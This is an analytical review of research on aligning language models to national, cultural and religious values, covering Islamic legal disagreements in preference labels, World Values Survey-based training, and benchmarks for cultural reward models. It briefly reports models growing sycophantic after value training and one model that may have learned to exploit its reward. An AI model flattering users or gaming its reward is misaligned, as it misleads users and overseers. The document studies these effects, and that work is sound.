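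It is also unclear whether the reference answers determined the reward. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues write that the judge scored each response against a reference answer, but the scoring prompt they print contains only the question and the model's answer, with instructions to give a score from 0 to 10 for accuracy, clarity, completeness and appropriateness. If that is the prompt they used, Qwen judged the answers from its own knowledge of Islam, and the model was trained with ordinary AI feedback on religious questions.

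### Does camel meat break ablution?

A single reference answer causes problems when schools of Islamic law disagree. For example, the Hanbali school requires Muslims who have eaten camel meat to wash again before prayer, while the Hanafi, Maliki and Shafi'i schools generally do not.

This question appears as the example in the prompt that Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues used to generate their test. The reference answer is that ablution is required, and it cites a hadith in which the Prophet instructs Muslims to perform it. Jurists of the other schools also know this hadith, but they commonly argue that a later practice replaced it or that it only recommends washing. A model trained toward this answer would learn to give everyone the Hanbali ruling, including a Hanafi who asks what their own school teaches.

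Developers can keep the difference by making the school part of the question.

| Question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| I follow the Hanbali school. Must I wash again after eating camel meat? | Yes | No |
| I follow the Hanafi school. Must I wash again after eating camel meat? | No | Yes |
| Must I wash again after eating camel meat? | Hanbalis say yes; the other three Sunni schools generally say no | Either ruling, given as the only Islamic view |

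The Bradley–Terry model compares answers only within a question, so the first two rows don't conflict. If 95% of the labels in each row follow the school's ruling, the best-fitting reward for "yes" is higher than for "no" in the Hanbali row by ln 19, or about 2.9, and lower by the same amount in the Hanafi row. If the developer removes the school from the questions and mixes equal numbers of labels from the two rows, both answers get the same reward, and the foreign model keeps whichever ruling it already favored. If one scholar from each of the four Sunni schools labeled the answers instead, three would prefer "no", and training at a low β would almost eliminate the Hanbali answer.

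The principles that Sencar and colleagues used call for answers like the one in the third row. Such answers work when the user's school is unknown, but a user who names a school usually wants its ruling. To give that ruling, a model needs labels like those in the first two rows, which none of these projects reports using. Sencar and colleagues also dropped a few examples on which their reviewers could not agree, so the model was not trained on some of the hardest disagreements. Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues meant to limit their test to questions with one answer and left disputed cases to later work, but the camel-meat example shows how easily a disputed ruling can be mistaken for a fact.

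### Accurate quotation and agreement with a doctrine

A model's answer can quote a religious source accurately and still disagree with a tradition's doctrine. For example, it can quote the camel-meat hadith word for word in support of a ruling that most schools reject. A system can check accuracy by searching a database to confirm that the verse or hadith exists and matches the quotation. Checking whether the answer agrees with a doctrine requires someone to say what the tradition teaches.

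Fanar 2.0 handles quotation and values separately. For quotation, the team excluded Quranic verses from the training data, taught the model to put markers around any verse it quotes, and checks those verses after the model has written its answer. For values, it uses preference training. Kadous and colleagues likewise distinguish invented verses from subtle value misalignment, and conclude that grounding answers in sources is "necessary but not sufficient." A sentence can conflict with religious values without quoting anything. Alsmairat's *Localization of Large Language Models to Arabic Norms, Culture, and Values* gives an example from Jais: "After Maghrib prayer, I'm going with friends to drink."

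Preference training can also target accuracy alone. In *Implementasi Fine Tuning Menggunakan Metode QLoRA Pada Sistem Tanya Jawab Hadits*, Azmi, Kurnia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer questions in Indonesian from a database of 65,811 hadith. They wanted the model to cite sources, decline unrelated questions and avoid drawing legal rulings of its own. Their first round of DPO used 496 pairs, whose preferred answers came from templates or GPT-4o, and made the model's behavior worse.

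For the second round, the model wrote both answers in 509 new pairs. The preferred answer came from a cautious sampling setting, and the rejected one came from a looser setting with an instruction that invited bad behavior. No scholar chose between them. Faithfulness, a measure of whether the retrieved passages support an answer, rose slightly from 0.633 to 0.676. By design, the model did not side with any school.

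Most tests of religious alignment measure knowledge. The test by Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues requires short factual answers, and *IslamicMMLU* (2026) is a benchmark of Islamic knowledge. *Do LLMs Distinguish Between Halal and Haram?* refers to cultural alignment, but its questions cover rituals, law and history. Like ACVA, all three could fail to detect when a model gives secular advice to a believer.

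*FaithfulBench* (2026) comes closer to testing agreement because it measures whether a model's advice upholds or undermines the user's professed faith. Its Buddhist part has 52 scenarios based mainly on the Dhammapada, a verse collection shared by Buddhist schools. An expert was still reviewing those scenarios when the paper was submitted.

### Christian, Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist models

The nearest Christian counterpart to Fanar comes from the technology company Gloo. Religion News Service reports that Gloo trains open models, including ones from Meta and Mistral, toward values the customer specifies. The process is proprietary, so it is unclear who produces the labels, how many there are or what part the Bible plays.

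Gloo's test is better documented. *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) describes 807 questions and language models that judge the answers. In the Christian version, according to Gloo's *Flourishing AI Insights Report*, answers earn credit for biblical grounding, theological coherence and moral clarity. The test measures agreement with a worldview, using principles that the AI judge applies. Rude Vulture's *Chinese LLMs Outperform US AI models in Christian values benchmark* reports that Gloo's own models scored between 72 and 85 on faith, while no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI reached 60. However, Gloo both designed the test and trained the winning models. Comparing Gloo's models with the Meta and Mistral models they were built on would be more useful.

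*Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a Hebrew model whose preference training started from a general collection of nearly 300,000 pairs. The developers added a few thousand more to correct specific behaviors, such as replying in the wrong language after reading a foreign web page. The added pairs concern language, not Jewish law. For Buddhism, *MITRA* uses scripture only as training text. There appears to be no Hindu model with published results from religious preferences or rewards.

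## Can a national values survey replace local annotators?

Religious scholars can explain what a tradition teaches, but a developer needs survey data, such as the World Values Survey (WVS), to know how many people in a country agree with it. WVS answers are public, so a developer who uses them doesn't have to hire annotators or worry that they all come from one city. But the answers are numbers on a scale, and most projects have used OpenAI's models to turn them into training data.

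### From a survey answer to a training example

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest way to convert survey data into training data. It takes 50 WVS questions on seven topics, including migration and religious values, and pairs each with a short answer. One asks whether men make better political leaders than women, and the training answer is "disagree" for English-speaking culture and "strongly agree" for Arabic culture.

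Fifty examples are too few for fine-tuning, so the team had GPT-4 reword the questions. For each question, they kept five rewordings that a similarity measure scored as close to the original, then made two variants of each by swapping in synonyms. This produced 500 new examples per culture, each with the same answer as the original question.

The method works only if the new questions mean the same as the old ones. In a study with 50 people, the team found that they generally did, but one of its own examples turns the goal of making one's parents proud into the hope "to bring vanity to my parents." A few such errors probably do little harm. A bigger problem is that each question has only one answer, so the model never learns that Jordanians disagree among themselves. For Arabic culture, the team averaged the answers from Jordan and Iraq. An average can be an answer that hardly anyone gives.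 If half of the respondents strongly agree (1) and half strongly disagree (4), the average is 2.5, halfway between mild agreement and mild disagreement.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 in this way cost about $6 per culture and raised its average score by 8.1%. In nearly all the tests, the model had to detect offensive language, hate speech, spam and similar content in nine languages. A model can learn what Arabic speakers find offensive without matching their views on women in politics, so the higher score is only indirect evidence about values.

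### Rewarding the dominant answer

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used the World Values Survey to reward a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. They first selected survey questions on which countries differ, such as those where most people in one country agree and most in another disagree. They then used GPT-4o to keep only the questions closely tied to themes such as gender roles, family obligations and moral permissibility, which left 62.

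For each country and question, the team wrote the dominant answer as a statement, called a norm. Iraq's norms include "family is very important in my life" and strong agreement that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. The team then grouped the 62 questions by meaning into eight clusters, such as religion and work ethic.

The training questions come from CultureLLM's data, 500 per country, without their answers. For each question, the system finds the nearest cluster and takes the target country's norms from it. The model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, writes several responses, and GPT-4o-mini compares each with those norms. A response scores +1 if it supports at least one norm and contradicts none, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is evasive or unrelated. GRPO then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

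The survey therefore replaces the annotators' opinions, but GPT-4o-mini still has to judge whether each response fits the norms. When Zhao and colleagues labeled 101 responses against the Chinese norms themselves, GPT-4o-mini gave the same label 81% of the time, so almost one reward in five was wrong by their standard. They did no such check for Iraq or Bangladesh, where a foreign model might apply the norms less accurately. The check also doesn't show whether a Chinese reader would like a response that fits the written norms.

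The rules leave little room for balanced answers. Suppose an Iraqi user asks whether a man whose father beat him must still pay for the father's care. A response that sets out both sides may contradict the norm about caring for parents and earn −1, while one that affirms the duty earns +1. The team gives a similar example, in which a user asks whether people who have cut off their family should still pay for an elderly relative's home or funeral. The Iraqi CultureRL model answers yes and cites Iraqi family values, while a version trained with SFT calls the matter complex and lists considerations. The first response is closer to the survey, but whether it is better depends on what the user wanted.

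### Results on three tests

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model for each of nine countries and one model for all nine. They compared each with SFT on the same data. The table gives averages calculated from their country results and shows Iraq separately because its WVS score rose most.

| Test | Original Qwen | SFT, one country | CultureRL, one country | SFT, all countries | CultureRL, all countries |
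|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WVS, average | 72.5 | 75.9 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| WVS, Iraq | 70.80 | 75.04 | 86.35 | 77.75 | 83.80 |
| Distance on Hofstede's questionnaire, average (lower is better) | 245.9 | 163.5 | 120.0 | 135.0 | 117.7 |
| Distance on Hofstede's questionnaire, Iraq | 81.93 | 123.56 | 62.24 | 75.29 | 54.12 |
| Detecting offensive content (F1), average | 41.2 | 42.7 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 48.2 |

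CultureRL beat SFT in most cases. Among the single-country models, SFT did better for Brazil on the WVS and for Bangladesh on Hofstede's questionnaire. Among the models trained on all nine countries, SFT did better for South Korea on the WVS, for Germany on Hofstede's questionnaire, and for Bangladesh, Germany and the United States on offensive content. For the United States, the single-country CultureRL model barely beat SFT on the WVS, 76.72 to 76.55.

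SFT on all nine countries' data raised the WVS average as much as CultureRL did with one country's data. If eight other countries' answers help a model match Iraq's answers, the model may be learning something general about surveys, such as how to pick from a scale. The larger amount of data could also explain the gain.

The original model was far closer to Iraq than to any other country on Hofstede's questionnaire, but Iraq was its third-worst match on the WVS. A country's score evidently depends a good deal on which questions the researchers ask.

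The distances on Hofstede's questionnaire also remain large. Luther and Brown set a limit of 90 for strong alignment, using summed distance. Zhao and colleagues use Euclidean distance, which is never larger than summed distance, so Iraq is the only one of the nine countries to which any CultureRL model could be strongly aligned by that limit.

For open-ended answers, the team took 100 value-related questions from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose between the responses of CultureRL and SFT. CultureRL won more often for most countries, which is consistent with its training on free-form responses, whereas SFT was trained to copy survey-style answers. But GPT-4o was given the country's full list of WVS norms when choosing, and CultureRL's training had rewarded agreement with those same norms, so a panel of Iraqis, for example, might have chosen differently.

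### What the WVS score measures

The WVS scores in the table are 1 − JSD, multiplied by 100. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of percentages are. For a country's split P and a model's split Q, with M their average,

JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),

where KL is the divergence that also appears in the β penalty. In base-2 logarithms, JSD runs from 0 for identical splits to 1 for splits with no answer in common.

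Suppose 70% of a country agrees with a statement and 30% disagrees. A model that agrees 40% of the time and disagrees 60% of the time takes the minority's side more often than not. The average split is 55/45, and

KL(P, M) = 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.55) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.45) ≈ 0.068,

KL(Q, M) = 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.55) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.45) ≈ 0.065.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.07, so the model scores 0.93. A second model always answers "agree", as the majority does. Averaging its answers with the survey's gives an 85/15 split. The survey diverges from that average by about 0.104 and the model by about 0.234, so the second model scores only 0.83. The first model therefore scores higher, even though it usually sides with the minority.

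This conflicts with CultureRL's reward, because a model earns the most by always supporting the dominant answer. The team selected questions on which countries differ from one another, but people within a country may also disagree, so a norm may reflect the views of 95% of respondents or barely half. A reward model trained on annotators' choices would preserve that difference, with a reward gap of about 0.85 for a 70/30 split and 2.9 for a 95/5 split. In CultureRL, the gap between supporting and contradicting a norm is always 2.

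The WVS scores could have gone up even if training was pushing the model toward the majority answer. If a model starts at 40/60 in the 70/30 country, its score rises to 1 as the majority answer becomes more common and the model reaches 70/30, then falls back toward 0.83. CultureRL may have stopped before that point, or passed it and still improved on a poor starting score. We can't tell which from Iraq's score of 86.35, because a model that never gave the minority's answer would score 86 on a two-option question with a 75% majority.

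JSD also ignores the order of survey answers. If everyone in a country rates God's importance as 10 out of 10, a model that always answers 9 and a model that always answers 1 both score zero. The Wasserstein distance takes order into account by measuring how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other. Scaled from 0 to 1, it is 0.11 for the first model and 1 for the second. However, it doesn't distinguish the two models in the 70/30 case, which are both at a distance of 0.3.

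Rewarding a model according to each answer's popularity can improve its accuracy while narrowing the spread of its answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) used GRPO to train a 9B Qwen model to play World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries. The reward for each answer equaled the share of people in that country who had given it. If 70% of a country agrees with a statement and 30% disagrees, agreeing earns 0.7 and disagreeing 0.3, so the model does best by agreeing every time. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but the spread of the model's answers fell from 73% of the human spread to 21%. To reward a 70/30 split, a developer would have to score many answers together and compare their proportions with the survey's.

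Ziaei also used DPO to train a much larger model, the 70B Tulu 3, on WVS answers. Its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, and its answers also moved closer to the real distributions by Wasserstein distance. But they kept only half of the human spread. For the five Western countries the share was 70% to 87%, and for Nigeria it was 11%. On whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average Kenyan answer was 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never. (GPT-4o did the same without any WVS training.)

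Some loss of spread is expected, because the model saw only a short description of each person and gave its single most likely answer. Ziaei estimates that even an ideal predictor would keep about 31% of the spread under those conditions. The model kept less than that for Nigeria, Kenya and Ethiopia. Survey training caused only part of the loss, since ordinary instruction tuning had already removed half of the spread before the model saw any WVS data.

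Supervised fine-tuning could in principle preserve how a survey's answers are split. If 70% of the training examples for a question carry one answer, the model that best fits them gives that answer 70% of the time. CultureLLM lost the split by attaching the same answer to every rewording of a question, and CultureRL lost it by turning each distribution of answers into a norm. Both discarded the record of how many people disagree, which is the World Values Survey's main advantage over a small group of annotators.

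### Training and testing on the same survey

The WVS is now a standard test of models' values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, uses 101 questions derived from it to test four leading models. CultureRL uses the WVS for both training and testing. Its norms restate answers to 62 WVS questions, its training prompts reword WVS questions, and its main test is the WVS. The published method includes no step that removes the training questions from the test. A model could improve by learning those answers, so the gain of more than 15 points for Iraq is weak evidence that the model learned anything broader about Iraqi values.

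CultureRL's results on Hofstede's questionnaire are better evidence because the team didn't train on it. The average distance fell by half. In the same comparison, CultureRL even beat a method that searches for prompts to fit that questionnaire. That method's average distance was 183.

Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) developed that method in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*. They left the model's weights unchanged and searched for a short string of artificial word codes that, placed before a question, brings the answers closer to a country's six Hofstede scores. Each score combines several questions, so holding some back for testing would have changed what the scores mean, and they tested on the WVS instead. The search reduced the error on Hofstede's questionnaire in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country. This success carried over only partly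 to the WVS, where handwritten cultural examples in the prompt gave a lower error than the search in 9 of the 16 combinations.

A cheaper safeguard is to leave a whole topic out of the training data and test the model on it. Czolgowski and Iyasele excluded every question about religion from training, then tested their models on one question, the importance of God on a scale from 1 to 10. They described 63 types of people by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model to answer 100 times as each type. They used Slovaks in place of Poles because the latest complete wave of the World Values Survey did not include Poland.

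They then fine-tuned the 11B Bielik and the 4B Qwen3, each on the five types of people it had matched worst, using those people's most common answers to other WVS questions. All five types were American for Bielik and Chinese for Qwen. Training took less than 15 minutes on one chip. The table shows the average change in Wasserstein distance, where a negative number means a better match.

| Group | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen, trained on Chinese |
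|---|---|---|
| The five targeted types | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American types | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese types | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak types | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that Bielik picked up patterns in how these Americans answer and applied them to religion. Their own explanation of the side effects suggests a simpler cause, which is that Bielik gave higher numbers to everyone after training. That helps with Americans, whose average answer is 6.7, and with Slovaks, at 6.4, but hurts with the Chinese, at 2.8. Bielik's five worst matches were all American before training and all older Chinese afterward. Half of the other American types improved and half got worse, which is hard to reconcile with Bielik having learned something general about Americans.

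Qwen became less like the people whose data it was trained on, but the result for the five targets is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that the model's small size and earlier preference training caused the shift.

Even a team that serves only Americans, and might not care about the results for the Chinese types, should care that results got worse for some American types. A shift that brings the model closer to one part of a population can move it further from another.

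### Everyday norms and simulated conversations

A survey records what people say they value, which may be a poor guide to how they behave, let alone to what a chatbot should write. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this gap in *From Surveys to Narratives* by training models on CultureLLM's version of the WVS, with and without other material. They trained a small add-on for each of ten cultures, then tested all ten on detecting offensive content in every culture's language.

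If the Korean add-on had learned something specific to Korean culture, it should score higher than the other nine on Korean text. To measure distinctiveness, the researchers divided each add-on's score on its own culture by the best score any add-on got on that culture, then averaged the results. The measure equals 1 if every culture's own add-on scores highest on it.

When trained on WVS data alone, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had a distinctiveness of 0.76. Its average F1 score fell from 30.00 without training to 27.98 in one table and 29.61 in another, even though it gave half as many unusable replies. The base version's score rose from 23.77 to 27.21, and it also gave fewer unusable replies. Adilazuarda and colleagues infer that survey training mainly taught the models to follow instructions. Better instruction following may also explain part of CultureRL's gains on offensive content,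 which were measured on much the same collection of datasets.

The researchers then added Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd, a collection of norms illustrated with everyday situations, such as how to treat elders at a formal gathering. In each cell, the first number is distinctiveness and the second is the F1 score.

| Model | WVS only | WVS and everyday norms | WVS, everyday norms and Wikipedia |
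|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 / 29.6 | 0.89 / 40.9 | 0.76 / 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 / 39.2 | 0.83 / 40.0 | 0.73 / 37.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 / 48.1 | 0.94 / 47.7 | 0.86 / 44.1 |

Everyday norms helped Llama a great deal but made little difference to the other two models. Llama trained on NormAd without any survey data scored 0.85 and 38.4, so most of its gain came from the norms. Adilazuarda and colleagues write that narratives consistently made the models more distinct, but that holds only for NormAd combined with the survey. Adding Wikipedia as well made two of the models less distinct than the survey alone did, and the third no more distinct.

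Training on the survey data also changed results that should have nothing to do with culture. On a test of general knowledge, the Llama base model scored 35.05 before training, 48.67 with the Bengali add-on and 19.74 with the Turkish one. Training on Turkish opinions about family is very unlikely to erase a model's knowledge of biology, so the drop seems more likely to come from trouble with the answer format than from lost knowledge.

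Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, trained models without any survey answers. They had Llama 3.1 70B play both characters in thousands of everyday scenes adapted to a country, for instance by moving a meeting from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. A GPT-4 model filtered the conversations. They then trained smaller models to continue the conversations and explain what each speaker intended, including what the culture expects of someone in that position.

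In the test, the models answered 44 WVS questions on social values and norms as 1,000 respondents from each of five countries: Britain, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan. Llama 3.1 8B matched the respondent's actual answer 39.7% of the time, up from 31.6%, and its average divergence from the national distributions fell from 0.601 to 0.511. Six of the seven models reduced their divergence, all except Qwen 2.5 7B, which had started closest to the national distributions.

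As a control, Liu and colleagues also trained Llama on mathematics problems in the same format. This produced at most about a fifth of the improvement, so most of the gain did not come from extra training alone. They left CultureLLM out of their comparison because its training data would have been their test data.

Their own method still depends partly on the WVS, because the role-play instructions drew on Hofstede's dimensions and on Inglehart and Welzel's map, which summarizes WVS answers. The conversations also reflect how an American model imagines people in Suzhou or Mexico. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may introduce stereotypes and suggest using real conversations instead, which would again require local people.

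### Side effects of value training

Training a model to hold certain values may also change its other behavior. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, trained versions of Llama 2 7B on 154 value profiles. Each profile rates the importance of ten values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition, security, power and pleasure. When given prompts likely to elicit toxic text, the original model produced it 17.0% of the time and the value-trained versions 30.9% of the time. The rate fell to 5% or 6% for versions trained on general instructions, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the increase.

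The training texts do not explain the harmful outputs either. They were arguments about social issues, and a toxicity classifier rated only 5 of more than 8,000 as potentially toxic. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models' outputs reflected the values they had learned, some of which are also associated with harmful behavior in people. Of the 154 value profiles, 140 came from real respondents in the European Social Survey, but the researchers had picked those who came closest to caring about only one value or one group of related values. A country's average profile would be much more balanced, so a model trained on it might show a smaller effect.

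*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result on safety. The researchers sorted existing preference pairs by the values expressed in each answer, then used DPO to train models toward one of 15 values, such as empathy, honesty or deception. Training toward positive values made the models safer, but it also strengthened other, unselected values, including some that conflict with the chosen one. Whichever value the researchers chose, the models became more validating and sycophantic. The 15 values describe conversational style rather than views on divorce or religion, but the increase in sycophancy matters for national projects too, because a model that tends to agree with its user will not uphold a local norm for long against someone who rejects it.

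Choi and colleagues reduced the harm by instructing their models to ignore the values associated with a given risk. In a national model, that would suppress some of the values the training was meant to add. It is safer to repeat the safety tests after value training, as the Polish team did after its preference stage. CultureRL's published tests measure whether a model can recognize offensive text, but not whether the model has become more likely to write it.

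## Do reward models recognize cultural values or surface cues?

AceGPT, Fanar and CultureRL used a general-purpose model to judge which answers suited a culture. That model may recognize the values in an answer, or it may respond to features that often accompany them, such as the country's name or the language of the reply. If it rewards those features, the model being trained will learn to produce them.

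In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test for reward models called the Cultural Awareness Reward modeling Benchmark (CARB). They then altered answers to see which features changed the scores.

### One right answer out of four

CARB has 8,576 questions in ten languages, which represent ten cultures (Arabic covers Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan). Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover four domains: commonsense knowledge of a culture, values, safety, and linguistics (mostly idioms and proverbs).

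The team usually produced the right answer by giving a strong model the question and a reference text about the culture. It produced the wrong answers by giving other models a text on the same topic from a different culture, such as American etiquette for a question about China. It then discarded any wrong answer that was too similar to the correct reference. In one Chinese question, the right answer says that tipping is demeaning because a superior does it to an inferior, while two of the three wrong answers call it a polite sign of appreciation.

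This is a sensible test of whether a reward model can spot a foreign custom presented as a local one, a mistake a foreign base model might well make. It does not test how the reward model chooses between two answers that many people in the same country would give.

The values questions, which come from the World Values Survey, have a further weakness. In one, the model must play a Japanese person and rate from 1 to 10 how far it agrees that science and technology make life healthier, easier and more comfortable. The right answer is about 8, the Japanese average. All three wrong answers reject the claim, and two give it a 1. A reward model could succeed by picking the odd one out, or by preferring cheerful replies, without knowing anything about Japan. A 1 also isn't a mistake about Japanese culture, since a Japanese respondent could give it. Asking the reward model to choose between an 8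 and a 5 would be a harder test.

Some safety questions have little to do with culture. In a Spanish example, a user swears while praising the police for arresting a hacker. The right answer lectures the user on respectful language, and one wrong answer joins in the swearing and suggests a few beers. A reward model that chooses the lecture shows a preference for inoffensive text, and that preference would be the same in any country.

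Student annotators checked 200 questions per culture, using the reference texts and machine back-translations. They agreed 81% of the time on whether the wrong answers were factually wrong, but only 72% on whether the right answers were culturally appropriate. The back-translations suggest that the annotators could not read all the languages, so their check is better evidence that the answers fit the references than that local people would endorse them.

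### Written judgments and bare scores

The team tested two kinds of reward model. A score-only model returns a number for each answer. A generative model reads all four answers, writes a comparison and names the best. The table shows some of the ten highest-ranked models.

| Reward model | Type | German | Chinese | English | Arabic | Average, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Generative | 83.4 | 81.4 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 76.5 |
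| GPT-4.1 | Generative | 85.3 | 78.3 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Generative | 84.5 | 80.7 | 66.8 | 68.6 | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Score only | 78.1 | 74.9 | 75.9 | 67.6 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Generative | 79.0 | 75.9 | 69.0 | 64.9 | 71.7 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Score only | 75.3 | 71.9 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 71.0 |

The best score in Arabic was 70.4, lower than the best score in any other language. Values were the hardest domain for every model, and safety was the easiest, with most scores around 80%. Anyone who looked only at a judge's average score would therefore overrate its performance on values questions, which matter most for cultural re-alignment.

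Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that generative models are better at this task, because they took seven of the top ten places. Size could explain much of that result, since the leading generative models are far larger than Skywork, which has 27 billion weights. Skywork also beat the generative Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion. The leading model, Qwen3-235B, may also have had a small advantage from familiarity, since it had translated the right answer in one published Russian example.

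In English, the score-only models did better than the generative judges. The team attributes this to linguistics questions whose answers barely differ, such as one offering three polite ways to decline a colleague's invitation. A generative judge tends to rate all three as equally good, while a score-only model has learned from pairs of answers to tell similar ones apart. This ability is useful when both candidate answers come from the same foreign model, as in AceGPT's data.

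### Do CARB scores predict the results of training?

A benchmark for reward models is useful only if the models that do well on it also train better language models. To check this, the team used each of 17 reward models to train a separate copy of the same 8B Llama-based model, using GRPO (β = 0.05) on 5,000 questions each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. The team then tested the 17 trained models on two sets of cultural questions, BLEnD and OMGEval, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers.

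CARB scores predicted the trained models' results well, with a linear fit explaining over 60% of the variation (r² > 0.6). For M-RewardBench, a general benchmark translated into many languages, the figure was under 10%.

That contrast depends heavily on one entry, the second of two in the published results for a reward model called ArmoRM. It scores 31 on M-RewardBench, where guessing between two answers would give about 50. Without that entry, the published scores give M-RewardBench an r² of about 0.35 on BLEnD and 0.23 on OMGEval, while CARB's r² values stay at about two thirds. CARB is still the better predictor, but a general benchmark is probably more useful than the original comparison suggests.

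The team also had 20 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to each question, and CARB again did better. However, this result is hard to use because the two published ranking tables differ on how well the same reward models chose, which should not depend on the benchmark.

CARB mostly predicts cultural knowledge here. The team describes its tests as knowledge-centered and doesn't report whether scores on the values questions alone predicted anything. A government could reasonably use CARB to choose a reward model that knows local customs, but these results don't show that the same model would move answers on divorce or religious authority toward local opinion.

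### Changing the answer and watching the score

To find out what reward models respond to, Zhang, Chen and colleagues took 100 questions each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and altered the right answers in four ways. For example, one Chinese question is which beliefs about the Chinese are true and culturally appropriate. The original answer is that they value collectivism, family ties and harmony.

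| What changed | In the example | How a good judge's score should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Core concept | Collectivism becomes individualism | Large change |
| Cultural label | "The Chinese" becomes "people" | Little change |
| Language | The Chinese text becomes Spanish | Little change |
| Wording | The same points in different sentences | Little change |

The team compared five score-only and five generative models. It measured the change in score for the score-only models and the change in the probability given to the answer's text for the generative ones. That probability is only a rough stand-in for the generative models' written verdicts. In a separate check on CARB, the two methods correlated least on values questions, at 0.53.

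Three models, the best score-only one and the two best generative ones, reacted most to the change of concept, as hoped. The other seven reacted more to surface changes. If one of those seven were used as the reward model, naming the country or using the expected language could affect the reward more than getting the culture right.

Some of these score changes are reasonable, though. Someone who asks a question in Chinese usually wants an answer in Chinese, so a lower score for a Spanish reply isn't necessarily a fault. The team also acknowledges that removing "the Chinese" makes it less clear whom the answer describes. Rephrasing is the least confounded of the three surface tests, and it had the least effect.

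Passing the concept test is also limited evidence of cultural understanding. A model that had learned only the widely repeated stereotype that China is collectivist would pass. The questions all came from the commonsense domain, so the experiment did not test how reward models react when an answer to a contested question is changed to take the opposite position.

In a second experiment, the team kept the question in one language and had the reward models score the same answer in ten languages. It converted each score difference, Δ, into a consistency value of e^(−k|Δ|), where k is a scaling constant, so the value is 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 as the difference grows. Consistency was low for most question languages. A Qwen-based reward model was most consistent with Chinese questions, while two others, based on Llama and Gemma, were most consistent with English ones. The team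 suspects that these differences come from the languages in each base model's pretraining text.

Language also affects AI judges in other ways. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that judges are biased toward higher scores in languages with less training data. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated a Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked a warning but passed the English original, which also lacked one. It also interpreted "cultural sensitivity" inconsistently between languages.

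A language bias does no harm in GRPO if all the answers in a group are in the same language, because adding the same bonus to every score leaves the advantages unchanged. But suppose a model writes eight equally good answers to an Arabic question, seven in Arabic and one in English, and the reward model scores English slightly higher. The English answer then gets a large advantage however small the bonus is, like the single B among seven As in the earlier GRPO example. A national project can avoid this by rejecting answers in the wrong language before scoring them.

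The team also trained a language model with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge and concluded that the trained model had learned to exploit the reward. The training reward peaked at about step 100 and then fell. The reward on the validation questions also fell, and the answers became more random. When a model exploits a reward, the training reward usually keeps rising while real quality falls. Because the training reward fell here, unstable training is at least as likely an explanation.

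### Teaching a judge to write its criteria first

The team's proposed remedy, Think-as-Locals, trains a generative reward model to write out weighted criteria before it compares two answers. Having to state what a local person would care about is meant to make the model less likely to rely on surface features.

Training uses GRPO with two rewards. The first is +1 if the verdict matches the label in the data and −1 if it does not. The second measures how much the written reasoning raises the probability the judge gives to the labeled verdict. For example, if that probability is 60% with no reasoning and 85% after the judge has written its criteria and comparison, the reward is 0.25. The judge can earn this reward with any reasoning that makes the labeled verdict more likely, whether or not a local person would reason that way.

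The training set has about 34,700 examples, including 11,865 from CARE, the native-speaker ratings described earlier, and 15,459 that the team held back while building CARB. The table gives average scores for Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. For comparison, the team retrained RM-R1, an existing judge that also reasons before giving its verdict, on the same data.

| Judge and training | CARB, before | CARB, after | M-RewardBench, before | M-RewardBench, after |
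|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Think-as-Locals | 62.6 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Think-as-Locals | 63.6 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Think-as-Locals | 71.4 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 89.5 |
| RM-R1 7B, retrained | 54.6 | 75.5 | 77.8 | 79.2 |

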